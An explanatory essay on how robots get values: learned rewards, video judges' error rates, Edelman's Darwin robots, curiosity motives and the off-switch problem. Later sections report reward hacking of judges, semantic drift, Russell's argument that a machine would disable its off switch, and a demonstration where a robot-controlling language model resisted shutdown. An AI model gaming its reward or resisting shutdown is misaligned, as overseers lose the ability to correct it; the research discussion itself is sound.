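A program can learn a reward from what people do or prefer, instead of interpreting a formula. In learning from demonstrations, an engineer steers the robot through the task or records a person doing it. The program then searches for a reward function that scores the demonstrated behaviour higher than the alternatives. Many functions usually fit the same demonstrations. For example, a driver who never exceeds 30 kilometres per hour may be obeying a speed limit or saving fuel, and the two goals would lead to different behaviour on a motorway.

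Comparisons are often easier to collect. People watch two runs, A and B, and pick the better one. A common model assumes that

probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, people should choose A 73% of the time, and if A scores three points more, they should choose it 95% of the time. The program adjusts the scores until they fit the answers as well as possible.

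Comparisons can also set the weights of terms that an engineer has already written. The delivery robot's steep short cut and level detour scored the same when one kilojoule of energy was worth three metres of progress. If people mostly prefer the detour, the weight must be above three. Comparing more pairs of routes would narrow the range. This finds a weight more directly than trial and error, but it depends on what people can see. They might prefer the detour because it looks smoother, and the program would attribute that preference to energy. The simulated claw that hovered in front of the camera had learned from comparisons of this kind.

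### Video judges and their error rates

People can't watch every run, so engineers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to check whether a robot has completed its task. Some language models write reward functions as code. A model that scores video of the robot's behaviour directly doesn't need an engineer to define a grasp by a rule, such as the brick being more than 3 centimetres above the table.

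*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts by robot arms from 14 collections, mostly of real robots. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, with a judge trained for the purpose. *OSCAR* (2026) checked GPT-5 on 100 clips of real robots. Each error rate in the table is the average of two rates, how often the judge accepts a failure and how often it rejects a success, so guessing would give 50%.

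| Source | Judge | Attempts judged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | RoboJev-27B | one type of arm, also used in its training | 4.8% |
| Chen | GPT-6 Astra | the same | 6.7% |
| Chen | RoboJev-27B | labs and robots not used in its robot training | 21.8% |
| Chen | GPT-6 Astra | the same | 22.2% |
| *OSCAR* | GPT-5 | 100 clips | 22% |
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 13 | average of 13 collections | 23% |
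| Navasardyan and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | assembly with close contact | 40% |

The judges did well on one familiar type of arm but misjudged more than a fifth of attempts elsewhere. Chen gave GPT-6 Astra only four images per attempt and RoboJev at least ten, so Astra might do better with more images.

Contact is the hardest thing to judge. In a video of the whole table, the gap between a peg and its hole may take up only a few dozen pixels. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the part that decided the outcome, the best judge's average rose by 2.3 percentage points. Longer reasoning didn't help, and a majority vote of the three best judges was only slightly better than the best one alone.

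Specialised training may not carry over to other data either. *RoboReward* (2026) introduces a judge that rates progress out of five. On the paper's own benchmark, it came first with an average error of 0.67 points, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.81. In the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, the same judge had an error rate of 38%, higher than that of most general-purpose models. In examples from *RoboReward*, another judge, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, rated real attempts to open a drawer. It gave five out of five when the drawer stayed shut and two out of five when the robot pulled it open.

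An error rate of 22% doesn't make a judge useless as a reward. GPT-5 accepted 66% of the real successes and 10% of the failures in the *OSCAR* test. If the judge made those mistakes at random, the average reward would be

0.10 + 0.56 × share of attempts that succeed

A robot that succeeds more often would still score higher, and training could work, only more slowly.

But the judge's mistakes aren't random, and a learning algorithm can search for failures that the judge tends to accept. Under this formula, a robot that succeeds every time averages 0.66. If another robot learned to hold its gripper where it only seems to touch the object, and the judge accepted that pose 80% of the time, that robot would average 0.80 and outscore the one that succeeds. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the model whose reasoning they examined tended to report success when the evidence was unclear, which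 is the error a robot could exploit most easily.

Chen built the software for using RoboJev as a reward but has not yet measured what a robot learns from it. He warns that a robot might exploit the judge's errors and that a judge with a low average error is not a safety monitor. Sampled images can miss a brief spill or knock, and they don't show how hard a gripper squeezes.

Engineers who use a video judge still have to write the instruction, place the cameras and choose the confidence score at which an attempt counts as a success. They also need force limits or penalties for damage that the cameras can't show. To check the judge, they need some human-labelled attempts from the robot's own workplace, since good results on one robot are weak evidence that the judge will work on another.

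## How do values acquired over a robot's lifetime differ from built-in ones?

When people give a robot a reward formula, a cap or a set of examples, they decide what counts as good before it starts work. Researchers in developmental robotics, who build machines that learn from their own experience much as infants do, have tried to leave part of that decision to the robot. Their robots start with a built-in signal but can learn to treat other things as good or bad too.

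### A signal for good and bad

The idea comes from Gerald Edelman, an American biologist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on antibodies and later studied the brain. In his theory, every brain starts with many different circuits, and experience strengthens those that took part in successful behaviour. This requires a part of the brain that registers success, which Edelman called a value system.

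Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, describes Darwin III, a simulated creature with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. One of its values was "seeing is better than not seeing". Whenever something strongly stimulated the centre of the eye, the program strengthened the connections that had just been active. Darwin III learned to follow moving objects without anyone programming the eye movements. Without its value networks, its behaviour never settled into a pattern. Edelman's group then linked another simulated brain, Darwin IV, to a wheeled robot a metre high, which learned to collect blocks and sort them. The robot did not do this when the researchers cut the value circuits.

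A value system, like a reward function, rates behaviour without prescribing movements. But it works inside the robot, so it can use only what the robot senses, not readings that exist only in a simulator.

The computer scientists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier recommended value systems for robots in their 1999 book *Understanding Intelligence*. According to Rohde and Di Paolo's *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, Pfeifer and Scheier argued that an autonomous robot needs some way of judging what is good for it. In *Interacting with the real world*, Pfeifer and Gomez include value among their design principles because it concerns why a robot does anything at all.

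Pfeifer and Scheier also saw a trade-off. A very specific value system leaves the robot little flexibility, and a very general one does little to constrain its behavior. For example, a delivery robot with the value "touching the depot's blue door is good" would learn to return to the depot, but the value would be useless after someone painted the door green. With the value "new experiences are good", the robot could learn many things, but it might also drive into a pond because that would be a new experience.

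### Darwin V: taste, sight and sound

In most early designs, the value system never changed. In *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994) simulated one that could change, because the value signal also altered the connections leading into the value system. Previously neutral cues could then acquire value.

Sporns, Almássy and Edelman (2001), in *Plasticity in value systems and its role in adaptive behavior*, tested this on a real mobile robot controlled by a neural model called Darwin V. The robot explored an area with two kinds of objects. Striped ones tasted good and ones with blobs tasted bad. Its behaviour developed in stages:

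1. At first, only taste triggered the value signal. The signal changed the connections between the robot's visual and motor neurons.
2. The robot learned to approach stripes and avoid blobs by sight alone.
3. Meanwhile, the signal also changed the connections from the visual areas to the value system. The sight of an object then triggered the value signal directly, before any taste.
4. In a further experiment, a sound reliably came before the sight of a bad-tasting object. The robot first learned to reject the object by sight, and later by the sound alone.

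Sporns and colleagues call the response to taste innate value and the response to sights acquired value. When they disabled acquired value, the signal never moved from taste to the cues that preceded it, and the robot quickly lost the aversions it had learned. This is probably because a robot that backs away from blobs no longer tastes them, so the innate signal doesn't fire and nothing renews the aversion. With acquired value, the sight of a blob can renew it.

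### Comparison with a learned value function

A learned value function also passes value from an outcome back to the cues that predict it. A common rule for updating it is

new value of a cue = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the next cue − old value)

where α is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. Suppose a robot hears a tone, then sees a block, then tastes it. The bad taste gives a reward of −1, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. If the robot tastes the block every time, the values change like this:

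| Encounters so far | Value of the sight | Value of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.23 |
| 3 | −0.88 | −0.45 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −0.89 |

The tone gains value later than the sight because it can only take on value that the sight already has. Darwin V learned in the same order. *Neuromodulation and plasticity in an autonomous robot* describes a later robot whose value signal followed this rule even more closely. The signal learned to represent predictions and prediction errors, including a precisely timed negative response when an expected reward did not arrive.

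The main difference is that engineers usually discard a value function after training, whereas Darwin V's acquired value kept working while the robot explored, so new experiences could change what it sought or avoided. Some researchers combine the approaches. Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) use a value function to represent what a stimulus is worth to an agent in a particular bodily state and judge the agent by how stable its simulated physiology remains.

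It is debatable whether Darwin V acquired new values or only learned more about an old one. Stripes mattered to it because they had come before a good taste, much as a restaurant sign matters to a hungry person. However, acquired value can drive further learning without the original outcome. In the simulation by Friston and colleagues, the model learned to tell sounds apart with no direct positive reinforcement, and even with slight built-in negative reinforcement, which the acquired value outweighed.

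An acquired preference can also persist after the reason for it is gone. *Learning in and from Brain-Based Devices* (Edelman, 2007) describes Darwin X, a robot that learned to find a hidden platform in a room with coloured strips on the walls. After the researchers removed the platform, the robot kept searching the place where the platform had been. Rats do the same, and a delivery robot might keep returning to a charging point it had learned to prefer, even after that point had closed.

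### What the designers still chose

There is a detailed list of what the designers fixed in Darwin VII, a later robot that also learned about stripes and blobs. The robot had about 20,000 simulated neuronal units and 450,000 connections. After about ten encounters with the blocks, it responded correctly by sight more than 90% of the time.

"Taste" was the electrical conductance of a block between the robot's grippers. The designers made high conductance good and low conductance bad, a choice Edelman calls arbitrary. If they had swapped the two, the robot would have learned to seek blobs. They also gave the robot three behaviours to start with: driving forward, backing away from walls and gripping any block that entered the gripper. Without the gripping behaviour, the robot might never have tasted a block.

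The designers also chose how the robot's senses were wired to its value system. In the supplement to the paper, Edelman explains that the connections from taste were fixed, while those from sight and hearing could change. The robot could therefore learn that stripes were good, but not that high conductance was bad. The designers also set the value signal to peak about a second after it began.

Darwin VII's experience determined which sights and sounds acquired value. When the researchers switched which patterns went with which tastes, the robot could learn the new pairing. It can detect that a striped block has turned bad at the first taste, but it is harder for it to discover that a block with blobs has turned good, because it has learned to back away from those blocks.

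### The robot that learned to avoid light

In Darwin VII, a new taste could always correct a misleading sight. Rohde and Di Paolo's simulated robot shows what can happen without such a correction. It had two wheels and two light sensors and had to drive to a series of lamps. They designed its control network by artificial evolution, testing many variants, keeping the best and changing them at random. They selected robots that both reached the light and produced a signal showing how close they were to it.

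This was difficult because each sensor could only register whether light was in view. One sensor pointed 60 degrees to the left and the other 60 degrees to the right, and each covered a half-circle. The robot that Rohde and Di Paolo analysed had no memory to speak of, so its signal depended almost entirely on which sensors were on:

| Sensors that see the light | Direction of the light | Signal | What the robot is usually doing |
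|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | behind | about 0 | searching |
| Right only | to the right | about 0 | turning to find the light |
| Both | within 30 degrees of straight ahead | about 0.5 | approaching |
| Left only | between 30 and 150 degrees to the left | about 0.8 | circling the lamp |

The rule worked because of the way the robot moved, even though seeing light on the left is no better than seeing it on the right. The robot turned right until its left sensor picked up the light, approached the lamp from the right, and then circled it anticlockwise, so the lamp was usually on its left once it had arrived. Averaged over a short period, the signal closely followed the true distance to the lamp.

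Rohde and Di Paolo then used the signal as a value system. They froze the part of the network that produced it and let evolution change only the three connections from the sensors to the motors. They now selected robots only for a high signal, no longer for reaching the light. Light seeking quickly deteriorated, although the connections changed very little. After 50 generations, the robot avoided the light.

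This could happen because of the sensor angles. A robot with the lamp 45 degrees to its left gets closer to it. At 90 degrees it circles the lamp, and at 120 degrees it moves away at half its driving speed. The signal is about 0.8 in all three cases, so a robot that keeps the lamp at 120 degrees will spiral outwards with the highest possible signal.

It can even score better than a robot that does the task. Suppose a light-seeking robot spends 20% of a run searching, 30% approaching and 50% circling. Its average signal is

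0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55

If another robot gets the lamp on its left after 5% of the run and then spirals away, it averages 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Rohde and Di Paolo call this "semantic drift". The rule that generated the signal stayed the same, but the signal's meaning had depended on habits that the robot then lost. Semantic drift resembles reward hacking, except that the proxy was accurate until training changed the robot's behaviour.

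A related experiment started with robots that could already find light, then evolved the success signal. Both light seeking and the signal were better on average when the robots' movements stayed fixed than when they evolved along with the signal. The researchers had expected the opposite. Even small changes in behaviour seem to have made the signal less accurate.

A study of a simulated light-seeking robot concluded that a value system can guide learning only if it is completely separate from the rest of the robot and has a fixed meaning, in which case the robot can't develop new values. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it examined only one simple robot in detail and used evolution over generations as a stand-in for learning within a lifetime. A compromise may also be possible, as in Darwin V, where taste keeps its fixed meaning while sights and sounds acquire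 value from it. The light-seeking robot had nothing like taste to correct its signal, because selection no longer depended on the true distance to the lamp.

An ordinary value function could fail in the same way if engineers froze it and trained a policy only to reach situations it rated highly, because its ratings come from experience with earlier behaviour. Most training programs avoid this by continuing to update the value function with real rewards.

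### Curiosity and competence as motives

Some value systems don't refer to any outcome in the world, such as light or taste. They reward the robot for exploring or learning. Merrick (2010), in *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, reviews several versions. The simplest rewards a robot for situations it predicts badly, on the assumption that it has something to learn there. However, some things stay unpredictable. Suppose a delivery robot's prediction errors on two successive days are as follows:

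| Situation | Error on day 1 | Error on day 2 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves blowing about | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Garden gate | 8 | 5 | 3 |

A robot rewarded for large prediction errors will keep watching leaves move in the wind, because it cannot learn to predict them. If it is rewarded for improving its predictions, it will instead practise with something it can learn about, such as a gate, until it has little left to learn.

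Merrick compared three such motives on a roughly crab-shaped Lego robot, which had one motor for its left legs and another for its right legs. Novelty favoured postures the robot had never been in or had not been in for a long time. Interest favoured moderately new postures. Competence favoured situations in which the robot was still learning to predict its own rewards. A fourth version received random rewards for comparison. Each version ran five times, for about half an hour.

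The robot repeated sequences of movements significantly more with each of the three motives (novelty, interest and competence) than with random rewards. With novelty or interest, it practised a sequence briefly and came back to it up to three times. With competence, it practised for longer but tended to practise a sequence only once. Most of the sequences were very simple, such as raising and lowering the legs on one side. A few were up to 106 postures long but had no clear purpose, and the robot never learned to walk.

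One version of the interest motive left the robot completely motionless. The robot always chose the action with the highest learned score, and untried actions had a score of zero. As it stayed in its starting posture, its interest fell to nearly zero but remained positive, so it had no reason to try anything else. The robots that stood still in earlier examples were mostly avoiding penalties, but this one had no penalty to avoid. Merrick prevented the robot from getting stuck by making very familiar situations unpleasant.

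Curiosity also coped better with noise than many researchers would expect. Novelty worked at least as well as interest on the Lego robot, even though random sensor readings look new and a novelty-seeking robot might be expected to chase them, like the robot watching the leaves. Merrick's explanation is that no particular random reading recurs often enough for the robot to learn to seek it.

An earlier, simpler Lego robot, with one motor for all its legs, did learn to walk, using a sequence of ten postures. Its version of the competence motive favoured repeated cycles and penalised staying in the same posture. Both changes brought the motive closer to walking, which fits Pfeifer and Scheier's trade-off. On the crab robot, the same motive led to so much exploration that its early behaviour was very unstable. These were short tests on a simple machine with an old learning algorithm, so they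 don't show what curiosity could achieve on current hardware.

Recent work often uses exploration to prepare robots for tasks that people set later. Hu and colleagues (2026), for example, used a method that encourages a four-legged robot to practise widely varied behaviour. The robot has some influence over what it practises, but not over what it is used for, and engineers can later specify a task with a reward formula.

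Curiosity is a built-in value, since engineers write the formula for novelty or improvement. The robot acquires the particular goals that this formula leads it to, such as opening a gate. Two robots with the same formula could therefore end up with different goals if one worked in gardens and the other in a warehouse.

### Rewards as products of evolution

Evolution, rather than an engineer, sets an animal's built-in values. In a Web of Stories interview, Edelman compared his robots' built-in value system to the one people inherit from evolution. Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this comparison into a formal account of where rewards come from. They separate fitness, which measures how well a whole life goes, from reward, which guides learning during that life. In their account, the best reward function is the one that gives its learners the highest average fitness across the environments they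 may face.

The best reward function can therefore include things that aren't part of fitness. Suppose the fitness of a delivery robot is the number of parcels it delivers. If its reward depends only on parcels, it uses a familiar route and delivers 10 a day. If its reward also depends on novelty, it explores for the first 20 days and delivers only 5 a day, then finds a short cut and delivers 14 a day.

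| Working life | Parcels with no reward for novelty | Parcels with a reward for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 200 | 100 |
| 45 days | 450 | 450 |
| 100 days | 1,000 | 1,220 |

Curiosity is useful only if the robot works for more than 45 days. In this account, curiosity and hunger are both rewards that exist because they helped earlier generations, though the animal that feels them needn't know why.

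Rohde and Di Paolo argue that fixed, inherited value systems work only in conditions that have stayed the same over many generations, and that values suited to completely new situations must come from somewhere else. A reward function written for summer streets has the same limitation when the robot has to cross ice.

Eureka has the same two levels, with its fitness score in the role of natural selection. Unlike natural selection, the score is chosen by people, who can change it when they notice a mistake.

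### Source, change, legibility and context

Because acquired values depend on experience, robots of the same design can end up with different values. Edelman reports that no two versions of Darwin III behaved identically, although their behaviour tended to develop in directions their shared values favoured. A company with 100 delivery robots could install the same reward-trained policy on all of them. If the robots acquired values on their own routes, the company might have to examine each robot separately.

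Acquired values would be harder to examine than a table of weights. Edelman's group could record every unit and connection in Darwin X, which had about 90,000 units and 1.4 million connections. But when they traced what had made a single unit fire, they found a very large number of possible paths. Recordings can also mislead. In some of Rohde and Di Paolo's robots, a unit whose activity tracked success also helped to steer, simply by passing on an inverted signal from the right light sensor. An observer could easily have mistaken that unit for the place where the robot judged its performance.

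| | Built-in values | Acquired values |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A designer's formula or fixed wiring, or evolution in animals | The robot's experience, guided by a built-in signal such as taste or curiosity |
| Changeability | Fixed until someone edits them; a trained policy then needs retraining too | Can change as the robot works, without anyone deciding that they should |
| Legibility | People can read the terms and weights, but may not foresee the behaviour they produce | Spread over many connections, so people have to infer them from behaviour and recordings |
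| Dependence on context | The criterion stays the same but may suit new surroundings badly | The criterion itself depends on the robot's body, habits and surroundings, and may lose its meaning when they change |

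## Are built-in values safer than acquired ones?

Built-in values are probably safer for the robots in use today, because engineers can read them, test the behaviour they produce and correct mistakes. Their main weakness is that they leave out whatever the engineers didn't think of. A harder problem is that much more capable robots might not let anyone correct their values, whether built-in or acquired.

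### Reading and testing a robot's values

Designers fix the goals of nearly all robots in advance. Rolf and Crook explain in *What if* that this lets designers make sure the robot's behaviour stays within agreed ethical norms. Designers can also look for the cause of a failure in what they wrote. After the Tempe crash, investigators identified the rule that had delayed braking, and Uber removed it. Finding and removing a value would be much harder if it were spread over the 1.4 million connections of a robot like Darwin X.

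Built-in values also require less testing. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its delivery robots bump into people less than once in 10,000 encounters. It needs about 30,000 test encounters without a single bump, because a robot that bumped into people exactly that often would have a 5% chance of getting through them all (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). If 100 robots run the same policy, each can contribute 300 encounters. If each robot has acquired its own values, the company needs 30,000 encounters per robot, or 3 million in all, and the results go out of date as the values change. Built-in values reduce testing in this way only if the company keeps both the reward formula and the trained policy fixed.

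A written formula doesn't drift either, whereas the light-seeking robot's signal lost its meaning when the robot's habits changed. In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that measures the machine's discomfort and that learning can't alter. A second, trainable part predicts future costs so that the machine can plan ahead. Hard-wiring keeps the intrinsic cost from changing, but someone still has to choose the right one. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls LeCun's analysis of these costs cursory and flawed.

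### What the authors didn't foresee

Rolf and Crook doubt that anyone can write rules for every situation a robot might meet. They imagine a household robot whose owner sends it to a cash machine. At home, the robot may pick up any object its owner wants, so it might never have needed a concept of property. If the cash machine doesn't pay out, the robot might not recognize that taking the money from someone else is wrong. More rules would help, but Rolf and Crook point out that the rules in a long list tend to conflict, and that simple rules give little guidance when every option harms someone.

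New technology can also make an old rule ambiguous. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of American property law, which traditionally held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to an unlimited height. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have let any landowner forbid flights overhead. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Lawmakers could adapt the rule because they could ask what it was for. A machine could not do that if its utility function recorded only the preference for unlimited ownership and not the reasons for it. Neither could a robot that learned people's preferences without their reasons.

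Built-in values also reflect the people who wrote them. Rolf and Crook warn that these values may match the designers' preferences better than those of the people the robot affects, especially in a different culture. For self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues list who might be affected: passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and society at large. Their survey also sets out ten published reward functions term by term, so readers can check whose interests are missing. If a reward function penalizes ending the run, the table counts that penalty as a term for whatever ended the run.

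| Who is affected | What might happen to them | Reward functions with a term for it |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | a slow trip | 10 of 10 |
| Anyone the car hits | a collision | 8 |
| Pedestrians | a car on the pavement | 2 |
| Other road users | a car running a red light | 2 |
| Cyclists and pedestrians | a close pass without contact | 1, for distance from other vehicles |
| Whoever pays for fuel | high consumption | 0 |
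| Residents | noise and exhaust fumes | 0 |

All ten reward functions encourage the car to get somewhere quickly, which mainly benefits its passengers and operator. Two have no penalty for collisions, and one of those comes from a racing game. Only one penalizes hitting a person or vehicle (100 points) more than hitting a tree or post (50 points). It also subtracts 100 points for driving on the pavement, even when the pavement is empty. Another subtracts 50 points for either a collision or running out of time.

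These formulas ran in simulators with no residents to disturb, so their gaps harmed nobody. Penalties for leaving the lane would also have kept some cars off the pavement. On a real street, however, none of the ten formulas would train a car to avoid a noisy short cut past bedroom windows at night.

Adding terms wouldn't settle how much each group's interests should count. Knox and colleagues expect the right weights to differ between vehicles and regions, and they had found no research on how to measure whether a formula serves the people it affects. But if the formula is published, a residents' group could at least see that it has no term for noise and ask for one.

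### Morality from a robot's own experience

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, argue that a robot's morality should be based on its own body and experience rather than on rules imposed from outside. They use Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to show the problem with such rules. To obey "do not injure a human being", a robot must understand the rule fully, perceive the situation accurately and work out every consequence of its actions, which present-day robots can't do.

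Their robot would start with something like a physiology, with simulated hormones and internal variables that it has to keep within limits, which would give it a basis for treating things as good or bad for itself. It would then learn from how people react. In their main example, the robot sees one person hit another and hears a cry of pain. It learns to expect the cry, works out who caused it, and uses that expectation when it chooses its own actions or decides whether to step in.

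Four numbers describe the robot's emotional state. Hope and fear stand for good and bad events that it expects, frustration for a good event that didn't happen, and relief for a bad one that didn't. Balkenius and colleagues combine them into a single score:

valence = hope + relief − fear − frustration

Suppose a robot is about to push past someone in a corridor. It has learned to expect praise for a quick delivery (hope of 0.4) and a cry of pain from the person (fear of 0.7), so pushing past has a valence of −0.3. Waiting has a valence of 0, so the robot waits, even without a rule about corridors. Balkenius and colleagues treat pride as the hope of praise and shame as the fear of blame.

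The robot could also learn something worse in the same way. If people praise it for being quick and nobody it bumps into ever complains, its fear stays low and it pushes past them. Balkenius and colleagues expect robots with different upbringings to develop different values, and suggest comparing them in the same test situations. That would be a useful experiment, but such differences make testing expensive for a company with 100 robots.

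Their paper is a proposal, and the values robots have acquired so far are much simpler. Darwin V acquired an aversion to the sight of bad-tasting objects, which is weak evidence that concern for other people could develop in the same way.

Rolf and Crook propose a similar system for robots that set their own goals. It combines built-in motives, such as avoiding damage, with social ones, such as empathy, obedience and the need for acceptance. The robot predicts which future situations would score well on these motives and makes the highest-scoring one its goal. A household robot with nothing to do might predict that a cake would please its owner and decide to bake one.

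They also describe how this could go wrong. The robot might use an ingredient that a visitor is allergic to. If it noticed that the neighbours' barking dog annoyed its owner, it might silence the dog, injuring or killing it. The robot's values again leave out the neighbours, because it learned them from the person it lives with. An engineer could find a missing term for neighbours by reading a reward function, but with this robot, people might discover the gap only after it had harmed the dog.

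Rolf and Crook accept that such robots might fail morally in the ways people do. They cite Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many participants obeyed orders to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks, and the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated those playing prisoners. A robot that seeks obedience and acceptance could be just as easy to lead astray. A person could mislead such robots one at a time, whereas a mistake in a shared reward function affects every robot that uses it. Rolf and Crook argue only that designers should think about the ethics before building robots that set their own goals, not that anyone should build them.

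### Why a robot might resist correction

Any of these mistakes is easier to fix if people can switch the robot off and change it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would have a reason to prevent this, even without a survival instinct. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which a machine that has to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch would help it succeed.

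Russell makes this argument about objectives that people write, but it would apply equally to an acquired goal. If a robot had learned to value a tidy house and treated that goal as final, it could not keep tidying once it was switched off.

His solution is to make the machine uncertain about its objective. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, reports his view that a request is evidence, but not proof, of what people want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and a robot that treated his request as evidence would have checked whether he meant to include his food and his relatives. Inverse reward design applies the same idea to a written reward function.

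*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) states the argument mathematically. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is *U*, which may be positive or negative. It can carry out the plan at once without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off.

Suppose a delivery robot plans to cut across a schoolyard. It believes there is an 80% chance that this is fine, worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that it is a bad idea, worth −30:

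value of acting at once = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

value of waiting = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by waiting, because a person who knows the answer will stop only the bad plan. A robot with a fixed objective would treat the plan as worth exactly 2 points. It would learn nothing from the person's decision, and it would lose 2 points whenever the person stopped it by mistake. It would therefore score higher by disabling the switch, unless the person never made mistakes, in which case acting and waiting would score the same.

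People make mistakes, so the robot's uncertainty has to be large enough to outweigh them. The table uses the same values of 10 and −30, on the assumption that the person is equally likely to make the wrong choice about a good plan and a bad one.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who never errs | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
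| 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 | 43% of the time |
| 95% | 8.0 | 9.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 3% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | never better, at best a tie |

A robot that is 99% sure will therefore accept correction only from someone who is almost always right. This is sometimes sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly confident would also refuse correction from a competent adult. A robot also has less incentive to defer to people as it learns more about what they want, so one that has worked in the same house for years might be less willing to stop than a new one.

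### What the off-switch result assumes

The result assumes the robot is already trying to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the robot's uncertainty must be well calibrated and that the robot must treat human decisions as reasonably good evidence. The robot has less reason to defer if it is overconfident or if the person is irrational.

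The game also assumes no penalty for waiting. If the delivery robot lost 1 point by stopping to ask, waiting would no longer be worthwhile at 99% confidence, where it gains at most 0.3. The game also includes only one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second to future work. But a delivery robot affects many people who can't reach its off switch. Its owner might let it cross someone else's garden when that person would have stopped it.

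Some proposals don't rely on uncertainty about the objective. According to *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests building agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, so they would gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. Conitzer proposes making shutdown the machine's goal and promising to switch it off once it has done a reasonable job. If the machine manages to switch itself off early, the work doesn't get done, but he sees no harm in that.

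Switching off a physical robot can cause harm, for example if a humanoid is carrying something heavy down stairs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines good shutdown behaviour relative to the circumstances. Digit, for example, kneels instead of cutting its power.

### Has a real robot resisted being switched off?

A language model controlling a robot has resisted shutdown, under unusual conditions. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, the model's task was to patrol a room using a robot dog's camera and movement commands. The room contained a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this less common, but didn't eliminate it in simulated trials.

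The demonstration shows that a physical robot can interfere with its own off switch. It is only indirect evidence for Russell's argument, because the model received a task in words instead of maximising a reward written by engineers. The model may have resisted because it reasoned that a shutdown would end the patrol, or because it imitated something in its training text. The other half of the argument, that uncertainty about the objective makes a robot accept correction, rests on a mathematical model and seems not to have been tested on a physical robot.

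Most of the walking robots in earlier sections couldn't resist being switched off in the way Russell describes. Their policies have no representation of an off switch or the person reaching for it. Their planning horizon is also very short. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward one minute away counts for less than a trillionth of an immediate one, so still being on a minute later adds almost nothing to the robot's total discounted reward.

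Even such a robot could learn by trial and error to avoid its off switch. If engineers let simulated people stop the robot during training and treat each stop like a fall, the robot earns less total reward whenever it is stopped. With a camera, it might learn to back away from anyone who approaches with an outstretched hand. Engineers could prevent this by leaving interrupted runs out of the training data or by giving the robot credit for the rewards it missed.

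Russell's argument therefore has little relevance to a walking policy, but it matters more when a language model or another long-range planner decides what the robot does. Such a system can recognise the button, understand what it does and find a way to avoid it.

### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, are more optimistic about machines that learn throughout their working lives. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they want rewards to come from the measured effects of a machine's actions instead of from people judging those actions in advance. For example, a cake recipe would be rated by people who had eaten the cake instead of by an expert who had only read the recipe. Relying on the expert's judgement also limits what the machine can learn, because it can't discover a better recipe that the expert fails to appreciate.

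They propose a reward function that itself learns. It combines signals from the world, such as cost, energy use or exam results, and adjusts the combination according to how satisfied people are. For a delivery robot, a simple version might be

reward = parcels delivered − *w* × minutes of loud driving

Suppose a delivery robot's score is the number of parcels it delivers minus *w* times the number of loud minutes. A fast night route delivers 12 parcels with 20 minutes of loud noise, and a quiet one delivers 10 with 5. If *w* is 0, the fast route scores 12 and the quiet one 10. After residents complain, the program raises *w* to 0.2 and the scores become 8 and 9, so the robot switches to the quiet route. No engineer had to think of noise in advance, but the robot needed a microphone and someone had to listen to the residents.

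Silver and Sutton see learning from experience as a safety advantage. A fixed system can become badly suited to a changing world, whereas one that keeps learning could work around broken hardware or notice that it is upsetting people. People could correct a bad reward function step by step, before it did serious damage. Experience in the physical world also takes time to gather, which might slow any rapid self-improvement. Silver and Sutton admit that machines acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene and may be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment with what people want.

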